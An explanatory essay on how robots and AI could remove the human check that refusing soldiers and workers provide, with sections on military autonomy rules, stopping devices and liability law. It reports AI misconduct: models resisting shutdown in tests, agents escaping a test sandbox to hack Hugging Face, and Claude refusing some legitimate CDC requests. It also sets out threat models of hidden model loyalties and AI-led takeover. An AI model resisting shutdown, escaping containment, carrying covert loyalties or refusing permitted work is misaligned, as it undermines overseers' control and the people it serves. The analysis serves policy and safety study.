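An employee who steers a home robot can protect a household by refusing to mix bleach with acid. Whether soldiers obey a government's order to fire on a crowd can decide who governs the country. Some researchers therefore apply the argument about missing humans to whole societies. They point out that people have needed many willing helpers to seize or abuse power, and they worry that AI systems and robots could do the helpers' work.

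### Why seizing power has taken thousands of people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument about sudden seizures of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A ruler needs soldiers and police to use force, officials to run the ministries, and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these groups can stop cooperating, which limits what the ruler can do to everyone else. If AI systems could do these jobs, a small group could take power without persuading thousands of people to help.

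They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could equip the armed forces with AI systems that are loyal to the leader personally instead of to the law. Someone at an AI company could hide a loyalty in a model, so that robots running it pass the army's tests and obey its generals until that person gives a different order. Or a few people could have sole access to the most capable models for a while, and use them to plan a takeover, hack their rivals or design weapons.

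Ordinary coups depend heavily on what officers expect each other to do. Officers have good reason to join the plotters if they expect the coup to succeed, and to resist if they expect it to fail. Robots that follow whoever holds the command codes do so regardless of which side is likely to win.

Robots would also let coup plotters rely on fewer, more loyal people, so they would not need the typical soldier, who might refuse. Suppose holding a capital takes 5,000 soldiers, and only 1,000 of the troops within reach would knowingly join a coup. Without robots, the plotters have too few. If one person can direct 20 armed robots, and each robot can replace a soldier, the plotters need only 250 people and can pick the most loyal of the 1,000.

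### A refusal in Moscow and a massacre in Beijing

In August 1991 a group of Soviet hardliners, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, held out in the parliament building with tens of thousands of supporters around it. The plotters wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to lead an assault on the building in the early hours of 21 August. Alpha's officers refused, several army commanders stalled, and the assault never began. Three men died in a clash with armoured vehicles nearby. Later that day the defence minister withdrew the troops, and the coup collapsed.

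The officers had mixed reasons. They expected an assault to kill many civilians, and they doubted that the plotters would win. Alpha had also taken part in a deadly assault in Vilnius that January, and Gorbachev then denied ordering it, so its officers had reason to fear being blamed again. Their fear of being held responsible therefore helped to prevent a massacre. A robot has no such fear, and Sparrow thinks punishing a robot is pointless for a similar reason.

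In Beijing two years earlier, a general's refusal did not stop the killing. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into the city to enforce martial law against protesters. A court martial later sentenced him to five years in prison. Other officers led the 38th in, and on the night of 3–4 June its soldiers and other units shot their way through the crowds towards Tiananmen Square. Estimates of the dead range from a few hundred to several thousand.

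As with the lorry driver who won't dump waste, a refusal stops the plan only if the organiser can't find a replacement in time. China's leaders had more than two weeks to replace Xu and could call on troops from all over the country. The Moscow plotters had only hours, and no ready substitute for the specialist unit they were asking.

Two cases can't show how often refusals matter. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 for *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008). They found that nonviolent movements were far more likely to succeed when members of the security forces changed sides. However, soldiers also change sides when they see that a government is about to fall, so some defections may be a result of success rather than its cause.

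### What robots add to software

Software can already do much of the office work of repression. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informants in a country of 16 million people. Phones and cameras now collect much of what those informants reported, and a language model could read it all without a clerk, who might deliberately lose a file. A government can also freeze a critic's bank account without sending anyone to the critic's home.

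A government still needs people to arrest critics, guard prisons and clear protesters from public squares. It also needs workers to keep the power stations running, and those workers can defeat a coup even when soldiers support it. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. A general strike shut down the city, many civil servants refused to follow Kapp's orders, and he gave up within days. Software could replace some of the civil servants, but replacing the strikers and the troops would require machines that can act in the physical world.

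These machines won't all become available at the same time. Armed drones can already kill people, but robots still lack the dexterity to handcuff a struggling person without injuring them. Most rulers need to make arrests more often than they need to carry out massacres. A ruler with drones but no human police could threaten a crowd with death but would struggle to arrest 500 people.

Replacing soldiers with robots would remove this check, but software can weaken it while the soldiers are still human. A ministry that reads its soldiers' messages could work out who is likely to refuse an order and post them elsewhere before giving it.

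### The slower version

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of human influence that could happen without anyone plotting it. They argue that people keep institutions in line explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because economies and states need their labour and cooperation. They think the implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

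States needed educated workers and motivated soldiers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live on oil revenue as partial evidence of what happens when that need weakens. Their governments depend less on taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Other governments could be in the same position if most of their tax revenue came from the profits of AI systems.

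On this account, the security forces restrain a government in two ways. A government can't do too much harm to the population it recruits from, because its own troops might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individuals and units can also refuse particular orders. Automated forces would weaken both restraints, and states that fear falling behind their rivals would find it hard not to automate.

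The comparison with oil supports the argument only up to a point. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, despite its large oil revenues. Rich democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work or serve in the army, partly because pensioners vote. Explicit influence can therefore outlast economic usefulness. A defender of the argument could answer that these pensioners live among millions of workers and soldiers whom the state still needs, so nobody has tested whether votes alone would be enough.

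*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. But if software kept improving while robotics stalled, a state might need few human clerks but would still need human police, who could refuse orders.

### A ruler with obedient robots, or an AI system with its own aims

Suppose a general orders a thousand armed robots to surround parliament, and they obey. Nobody there would refuse the order, and making the robots more obedient would only make the coup easier. Davidson and his co-authors are mainly concerned with this kind of case. The AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) introduces his recent subject as the threat of humans using AI to stage a coup.

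An AI system that controls the robots could also send them to parliament for its own ends, without any human order. Nobody outside the system's control could then refuse its instructions or cut its power. If the troops were human, the system would have to deceive or persuade thousands of people. Robots that reliably obeyed humans would prevent a coup when the AI system itself is behind it.

The first threat requires less speculation about motives, because people have often tried to seize power. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. But the two threats are connected. A ruler who has dismissed human troops has nobody to send against the machines if they stop obeying. And if a company employee has hidden a loyalty in the robots, the army might think the machines have turned on their owners when they are in fact following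 a person.

The two threats also call for conflicting designs. Robots that refuse some human orders protect against a general who wants to seize power, but they are dangerous if they judge badly which orders to refuse.

### How far armies have automated force

In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that it had taken a Russian position and several prisoners in the Kharkiv region using only flying drones and ground robots. Pilots steered the machines from a distance and could have refused to attack, but the brigade did not need infantry willing to walk up to the position.

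Radio jamming gives armies a stronger reason than wages to remove the pilot too. A jammed drone loses contact with its operator and usually misses. Some Ukrainian drones can therefore lock on to a target the pilot has picked and fly the last stretch alone. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to around 70–80%. The pilot still chooses the target, but nobody can call the drone back if the link then fails and a child walks into view.

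Weapons that choose their own targets are rarer. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports activists as saying that in a few conflict zones, armies have used drones that can strike independently, but that they have not deployed them widely.

American policy requires human judgement but does not specify how much. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, and most weapons that select and attack targets on their own need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. According to an official cited by Breaking Defense, the directive does not ban any particular weapon.

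The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because no single level of judgement suits every weapon. The directive doesn't cover cyber operations, mines or unarmed machines, so a fleet of surveillance drones falls outside it. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the latest revision for keeping the ambiguity and for allowing sales abroad, which would end the United States' exclusive control of the weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* interprets the rule as requiring that commanders and operators be able to understand, intervene in and override a system. The quoted wording doesn't clearly require that much, since an officer who carefully decides to launch a weapon has exercised judgement even if nobody can call the weapon back.

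Even the strict interpretation would not preserve the check that Davidson and his co-authors describe, because the directive doesn't set the number of people who have to agree. One general could exercise judgement over a thousand robots. The directive is also internal policy, which the department can rewrite. In June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee endorsed a draft defence bill that would write the human-judgement requirement into law and also require "ultimate human responsibility".

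International rules are further off. A week-long review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting to negotiate a set of rules, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. The 128 countries in the talks decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. Russia blocked formal negotiations, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Activists quoted by ABC News also blamed the United States for weakening the text. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement".

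A treaty from these talks might do little to protect a crowd from its own government. The convention under which the countries are negotiating covers armed conflict, including civil war, but explicitly excludes riots and other internal disturbances, so police robots used against crowds would need separate rules.

### Soldiers often obey, and robots need mechanics

One objection is that the human check was never strong. Soldiers are trained to obey, can face prison for refusing, and are often told that the people in front of them are terrorists. The 38th Group Army fired even though its commander had refused to lead it, and most of Milgram's participants continued to the last switch without any threat of punishment.

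Counting refusals understates their effect, though, because a ruler who expects troops to refuse may never give the order. The check also doesn't have to work often to matter. If soldiers refused in only one of every five attempted seizures of power, they could still spare whole countries from years of dictatorship.

Soldiers also stage many coups, including most of the 457 that Powell and Thyne counted. Robots that took commands only from a lawful civilian government could make coups by a country's own officers less likely. Whether automation adds to the danger therefore depends on who can command the machines and how hard it is for one person to take control of them.

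Another objection is that robot armies still need people to maintain and arm them. If these people walked out, the robots would eventually stop working.

A mechanics' strike would be a weak defence against a quick seizure of power. The Moscow coup lasted three days, and a stock of charged batteries and spare machines might last that long. A strike would be a better defence against a long dictatorship. Mechanics are also less likely than soldiers to know what they are helping with, because they repair drones in a depot and do not see the crowd in the square.

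### Who decides what a military machine refuses

Engineers could also build robots that refuse unlawful orders. Such robots wouldn't get frightened or angry. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers and governments make AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with coups. But if every robot runs the same model, anyone who can edit the model's refusals can remove them from every robot at once. A minister with access to the software might only need to update it, instead of finding other officers as General Xu's superiors had to.

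The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is partly about who should set such limits. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's terms for the military always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

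On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. Three days later, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk. That label lets the government exclude a supplier for reasons such as possible sabotage.

The government argues that voters elect a president, not Anthropic, to command the armed forces. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (quoted in Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that the military can't plan properly if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Anthropic replied that it had never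 sought a part in operational decisions and that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use.

A company that can forbid a use of force has a power that nobody elected it to hold, and its next chief executive might use that power differently. But "all lawful uses" is a weak safeguard against a government abusing its power, because that government's own lawyers are usually the first to decide what is lawful.

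The courts have so far disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, although the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge wrote that the law did not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as that kind of risk.

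On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings before.

Anthropic's two restrictions were a much weaker check than a soldier's refusal to fire, which prevents that shot. Judge Lin found that the restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used Claude, so it might never have found out if the military broke the contract.

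Refusals that developers train into a model take effect immediately, but they can block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

Suppliers' employees can also refuse. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, as Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* recounts. Google did not renew the contract, but other companies took over the work. A customer with several suppliers can get round a refusal, much as China's leaders got round General Xu's.

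Legislators, rather than the company or the minister, could decide which orders the robots must refuse, and could require several institutions to approve any change. The robots would still have to work out which orders are lawful, and plotters rarely admit that they are acting illegally. The Moscow hardliners announced that Gorbachev was too ill to govern and that the vice-president had taken over under the constitution, so a robot instructed to obey the lawful president would have had to determine whether Gorbachev was really ill.

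## What could replace the human: stopping devices and liability law

According to premise 5, nothing automatically replaces the people whom robots remove. Existing devices can do part of those people's job of stopping harm, and most of these devices are older than robot foundation models. A robot needs judgement to work out whether an order is lawful, but not to stop when somebody presses a red button. Liability law, which the European Union is about to change, would determine who answers for harm.

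### What each device can stop

An emergency stop halts a machine when somebody presses a button, whatever the software is doing. AI models have resisted shutdown in some tests, so the button should act directly on the power supply instead of sending the model a request. Standards for industrial machines allow an emergency stop either to cut the power at once or to slow the machine under control first. Neither method helps when a robot has no safe way to halt. An emergency stop can prevent harm that unfolds slowly enough for somebody to see it coming. Because it still depends on a person to press the button, it strengthens a human check but doesn't replace it.

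Other devices work when nobody is watching. Robots that share a factory floor with people often slow down or stop when someone comes close. In simplified form, the robot has to detect a person at this distance:

S = v_h (t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d

Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, t_r the time the robot takes to react, t_s the time it takes to stop after reacting, and d the distance it covers while stopping. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second. The robot moves at 1 metre a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds, and takes another 0.3 seconds and 15 centimetres to stop. It must detect the person at least 89 centimetres away to avoid a collision. Stopping at this distance works in a wide factory aisle. In a hall a metre wide, the robot would stop whenever somebody walked past, and its owner would soon look for a way to turn the feature off.

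A force limit allows a robot to touch people but caps how hard it can press. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, describes ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that lists how much force, pressure and energy the human body can take. The limit for steady force on the chest is 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms. A robot that keeps to such limits won't crush a worker against a wall, but it can still bring a patient the wrong tablets or put bleach next to acid. Such limits also wouldn't have prevented the injury in the case of the broken wrist, because the robot never touched the visitor.

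A geofence is a boundary on a digital map that a machine may not cross. It can keep a drone away from a runway, but it doesn't prevent harm inside the permitted area. It would have kept the bleach out of bay 14 only if somebody had marked the bay as off limits, and anyone who knew to do that could have corrected the stock record. A geofence works only if the machine can determine its location accurately, and Feng and colleagues note that attackers can disrupt this with false GPS signals. Manufacturers can also remove geofences. In January 2025 the drone maker DJI stopped blocking flights in restricted areas of the United States and began showing pilots a warning instead.

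A separate safety controller is a simple computer, ideally with its own sensors, that can overrule the main software. Because it does so little, engineers can test it thoroughly. The standard IEC 61508 grades such controllers by how often they fail dangerously. The second of its four levels requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or 114 years of continuous running. No human supervisor could match this for a rule such as "stop if anything crosses the light beam". But the grade measures only how reliably the controller applies its rule, and the rule may not cover everything that can go wrong. To notice an acid label, the controller would need a learned model that interprets images, and engineers have no accepted way to grade one. The controller also has to stay switched on, and the factory-fitted emergency braking in Uber's test car had been switched off.

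Of the safeguards here, only the refusals that developers train into a model depend on what an order means. A model trained this way can refuse to put bleach in somebody's drink, which a force limit would allow. But it won't catch an order like "Clear the hall, quickly", which is harmless as worded but can be dangerous in some situations. Feng and colleagues make the same point about text-based safeguards in general, and recommend that robots also check each planned action against physical limits, with hardware that can block unsafe commands.

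Devices can replace the human in preventing collisions, crushing and straying out of bounds, and they probably work better than a tired supervisor. They work much less well when the danger depends on what an object is or why somebody wants it moved. Each device covers the harms its designers foresaw, whereas a worker who smells chlorine can react even if nobody planned for a leak. A chlorine sensor could also detect the leak, but only if somebody had thought to install one.

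### Rules that require the devices

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery will create some of the pressure to install stopping devices in Europe. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work. It requires that machines with "self-evolving behaviour" stay within a defined task and movement space, and that people can correct them at any time. That wording fits a robot that keeps learning in use better than one whose model finished learning before delivery.

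Article 14 of the EU's AI Act aims to keep a human check on high-risk AI systems. It requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes guarding against automation bias, overriding the system and stopping it in a safe state. No provider has to comply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards by the time of that update.

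The same amendment removed machinery from the rules that apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Even then, if a manufacturer of other products has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A surgical robot that reaches the market in July 2028 could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

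Trade unions object to the delay for machinery. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes an imagined forklift with an AI system that should brake before a collision. The system fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind boxes, and the driver brakes just in time. Nothing records whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. In this example, the driver can act as the backup for a stopping device only because they are still in the seat.

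Ståhl and Romani fear that the requirements will come back weaker. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that lawmakers meant to reorganise the duties rather than remove them, but agrees that the effect depends on what the Commission writes. Whatever it writes, the experiments on human overseers give little reason to expect much from a rule that only makes oversight possible.

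### What the injured visitor would have to prove

When the devices fail, somebody has to pay. The visitor whose wrist broke when a home robot pulled away the rug could rely on three kinds of rule:

| Kind of claim | What the visitor must prove | Who would pay | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Somebody failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the fall | The careless person or company | The best evidence is in the company's files |
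| Product liability | The robot was defective, and the defect caused the fall | The manufacturer, and sometimes the importer or seller | Experts have to examine the software |
| Strict liability for operating a robot | The robot caused the fall | Whoever the law names, such as the owner | Few laws impose it on robots |

The visitor would probably lose a negligence claim against the owner, who gave an ordinary order and didn't know that anyone was in the hall. A claim against the company could succeed if its engineers had skipped an obvious test or ignored complaints about rugs. The visitor would need the company's internal emails and test results to find that out.

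A product liability claim is about the robot itself rather than the engineers' conduct. In many American states the visitor would have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. It is easy to describe one, such as a robot that checks for people before it pulls anything along the floor. Proving that the check would have worked reliably is harder and, as Koopman warns about robotaxis, expensive. If treatment and lost wages came to $30,000 and an expert charged $40,000 to examine the software, few lawyers would take the case, even with a good chance of winning.

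Strict liability would save most of that money, because the visitor would only have to show that the robot pulled the rug. German law already applies strict liability to cars, so a car's registered keeper generally has to pay for injuries it causes, even if nobody drove carelessly. For robots, who pays also affects prevention. An owner who has to pay can keep the robot switched off when guests are due, but only the manufacturer can change how it handles rugs.

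Ingold (2026), in *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook*, proposes that companies in the United States be liable only for negligence if they follow an established safety framework, and face strict liability if they don't. This would reward companies for following the standards, but the standards have gaps. Ingold points out that the standard for personal-care robots doesn't reflect foundation models, and that the first standard for two-legged robots covers only industrial workplaces. The proposal would also leave the visitor without compensation if the robot pulled the rug even though the company had followed every rule.

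### What changes in Europe on 9 December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 and counts software as a product. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect. In judging this, courts must take into account any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer that still controls a robot's software can't escape liability by showing that the software became defective only after delivery.

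The visitor still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. Chambers' *Defective by Design* observes that this has been hard because manufacturers know far more about their products than the people injured by them do. The directive reduces that advantage. If the visitor presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's log. The court presumes that the robot was defective if the company doesn't comply, if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the visitor need only show that a defect or the causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

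Pulling a rug from under someone looks like an obvious malfunction. The company might argue that the robot did what the owner ordered, since the rug was in the hall. I think most courts would reject that argument, because people can reasonably expect a home robot to notice when someone is standing on a rug.

The directive also makes it harder to shift the blame to the owner. A hasty order from the owner doesn't reduce what the company owes the visitor, although the visitor's own carelessness might. The company also can't exclude this liability in its terms of sale. If the model's developer supplied a defective component, the visitor can claim the full amount from either the developer or the robot's manufacturer, who then have to settle their shares between themselves. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the visitor can claim from the importer, which could matter for robots such as the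 R1, a humanoid that the Chinese company Unitree was selling for $4,900, according to Ingold.

The directive leaves some gaps. A company can generally avoid paying if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and not for property they use exclusively for work. A worker who breathed in chlorine could claim against a robot's manufacturer, but the warehouse company couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of corroded machinery. Robots on the market before 9 December stay under the 1985 rules.

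Each member state also has to pass its own law. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, tells German readers that the new rules cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, found that Austria's parliament still had no government bill five days before the deadline. Private parties normally can't bring claims against each other under a directive until it becomes national law, so an Austrian visitor might have to rely on the old rules for a while.

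The Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 that would have made negligence claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want new liability rules, while centre-right members consider the AI Act sufficient. The AI Act can require robots to be safer, but it doesn't provide compensation for people they injure.

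### Naming the responsible company in advance

Victims can get compensation more easily when the law already says whom to claim it from. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, answer to a regulator for how its cars drive, and requires it to have a good reputation and sound finances. An injured person doesn't have to sue that company, because under a 2018 Act the insurer pays for accidents that an insured car causes while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. In 2025 the government planned to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. Neither Act covers robots in homes.

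In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, officers in the state have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The notice is not a fine, but it goes to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend the company's permit. That could take a whole fleet off the road, which is a heavier threat to the company than a ticket is to one driver.

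The same California law lets emergency services tell a company to keep its driverless cars out of an area, such as the streets around a fire, and gives the company two minutes to send its fleet the instruction. A police officer would need much longer to turn back the same number of human drivers one by one.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The law is less clear about who is liable when an AI system does damage before anyone has sold it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No person carried out the attack. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack in San Francisco.

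The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames OpenAI for choosing the risk, so it does not depend on finding a human attacker. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. All the faults it alleges are human decisions or omissions. It says OpenAI deliberately left out protections during tests, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about how closely it controlled them.

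The state relies on its unfair competition law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that endangers the community. Neither requires proof that OpenAI sold a defective product. Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack.

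The lawsuit shows that a state can sue a developer over an act no person performed, but it isn't yet clear that the state can win. Public nuisance claims against companies have had mixed results. California's courts used public nuisance law to make paint manufacturers pay towards removing lead paint from homes, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to extend it to the sale of opioids. OpenAI can also argue that it didn't foresee this attack. That argument is weaker if, as the complaint alleges, the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

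Even a victory would bring only partial accountability. It could produce an explanation, penalties and a court order, but the state is not seeking damages on Hugging Face's behalf. The complaint names two OpenAI organisations and up to 100 unidentified defendants, but no executive. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* announces a case against both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, but that case concerns the release and marketing of ChatGPT, not the break-in.

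European law might offer less help in a similar case. The Product Liability Directive doesn't entitle companies to compensation. The AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Lawyers could argue about whether a test that escapes onto the internet counts as a real-world test. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament whom Stanciuc quotes, wants a liability law that covers testing and development.

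If a robot under test got out of a laboratory and injured a passer-by, the victim would have a simpler case than California's. Negligence law has long covered companies that fail to contain dangerous things, and the victim wouldn't have to show a danger to the whole community.

### Who controls the robot's log

Defenders of robots argue that robots make accountability easier because they record what they do. A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 supports this argument. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then misclassified the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. The human driver fled, but the Cruise car stayed at the scene and had video of what had happened.

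But Cruise had the video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused the company of not showing the agency the part with the dragging, and suspended its driverless permits. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal regulators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Officials could use the recording to hold the company to account only because they eventually obtained all of it.

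In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the car had recorded data around the time of the crash, but Tesla said for years that it couldn't find the key file. The plaintiffs had to hire an expert, who retrieved it from the car's computer. Tesla's lawyers told the jury that the company had handled the matter clumsily but hadn't hidden anything. The family of a visitor with a broken wrist probably wouldn't pay for that kind of search.

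Even a complete log shows only what the robot detected. The log can still help the visitor in a product liability case, where the defect may be the robot's failure to detect someone. If the robot has deleted its camera images, the log is less useful for settling a disagreement between the company and the visitor about where the visitor was standing.

The new European directive deals better with who owns the log than with whether the log is accurate. A court can order a company to disclose its log and present the data in an understandable form, though the court must also protect trade secrets. But a court order can't recover data that the robot never recorded, which is the problem facing the forklift driver in Ståhl and Romani's example. The machinery regulation requires some safety systems to keep data on their decisions for a year, but for the authorities rather than for injured people.

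Robots can provide better evidence than human witnesses if the law specifies what they must record, for how long, and who may see it. Without such rules, the party that holds the log is usually the one with the most to lose from it.

### Insurance, and harms too large to pay for

Insurance makes victims more likely to be paid, and it can also help prevent harm. An insurer that has to pay for injuries can refuse to cover robots without a separate safety controller, or charge their owners more. It can also change its terms every year, which is usually faster than a legislature can change the law.

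But an insurer can't set a price without knowing how often robots injure people. Suppose 10,000 home robots have each worked for a year without killing anyone. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record is consistent with a true rate as high as three deaths per 10,000 robots a year. If each death costs $5 million, the fair premium could be anything from almost nothing to $1,500 per robot a year, which is nearly a third of the price of an R1. A cautious insurer will charge near the top of that range or decline the business. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies.

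Robots that share a model also pose a problem for insurers, because they can all fail at the same time. An insurer that covers 10,000 human drivers can expect their accidents to be spread over the year. A faulty update could make 10,000 robots start pulling at rugs in the same week, and the insurer would face all the claims at once.

Liability also deters a company only up to what it can lose. Suppose a start-up worth $5 million sells a robot with a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, but the owners can lose only their $5 million, so their expected loss is $50,000. They would therefore lose money by buying a $1 million safety device that removed the risk, even though it would prevent far more harm than it cost. Compulsory insurance narrows the gap, but only up to the amount insured. California requires companies that test driverless cars to show that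 they can pay $5 million in damages, which would cover a serious crash but not a failure across a whole fleet.

The European directive allows but doesn't require member states to set up a fund, preferably without public money, to compensate victims if the company goes bankrupt. International conventions on nuclear power go further, making the plant's operator liable without proof of fault and requiring it to hold insurance or other financial security. Governments that wanted the same for large robot fleets would have to decide how big a disaster to plan for.

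Damages can cover the visitor's treatment and lost wages, but they can't replace someone who has died, and no company could compensate the victims of a disaster that killed thousands. For harms on that scale, liability can't make up for a missing circuit breaker, so safeguards have to work before the robot acts.
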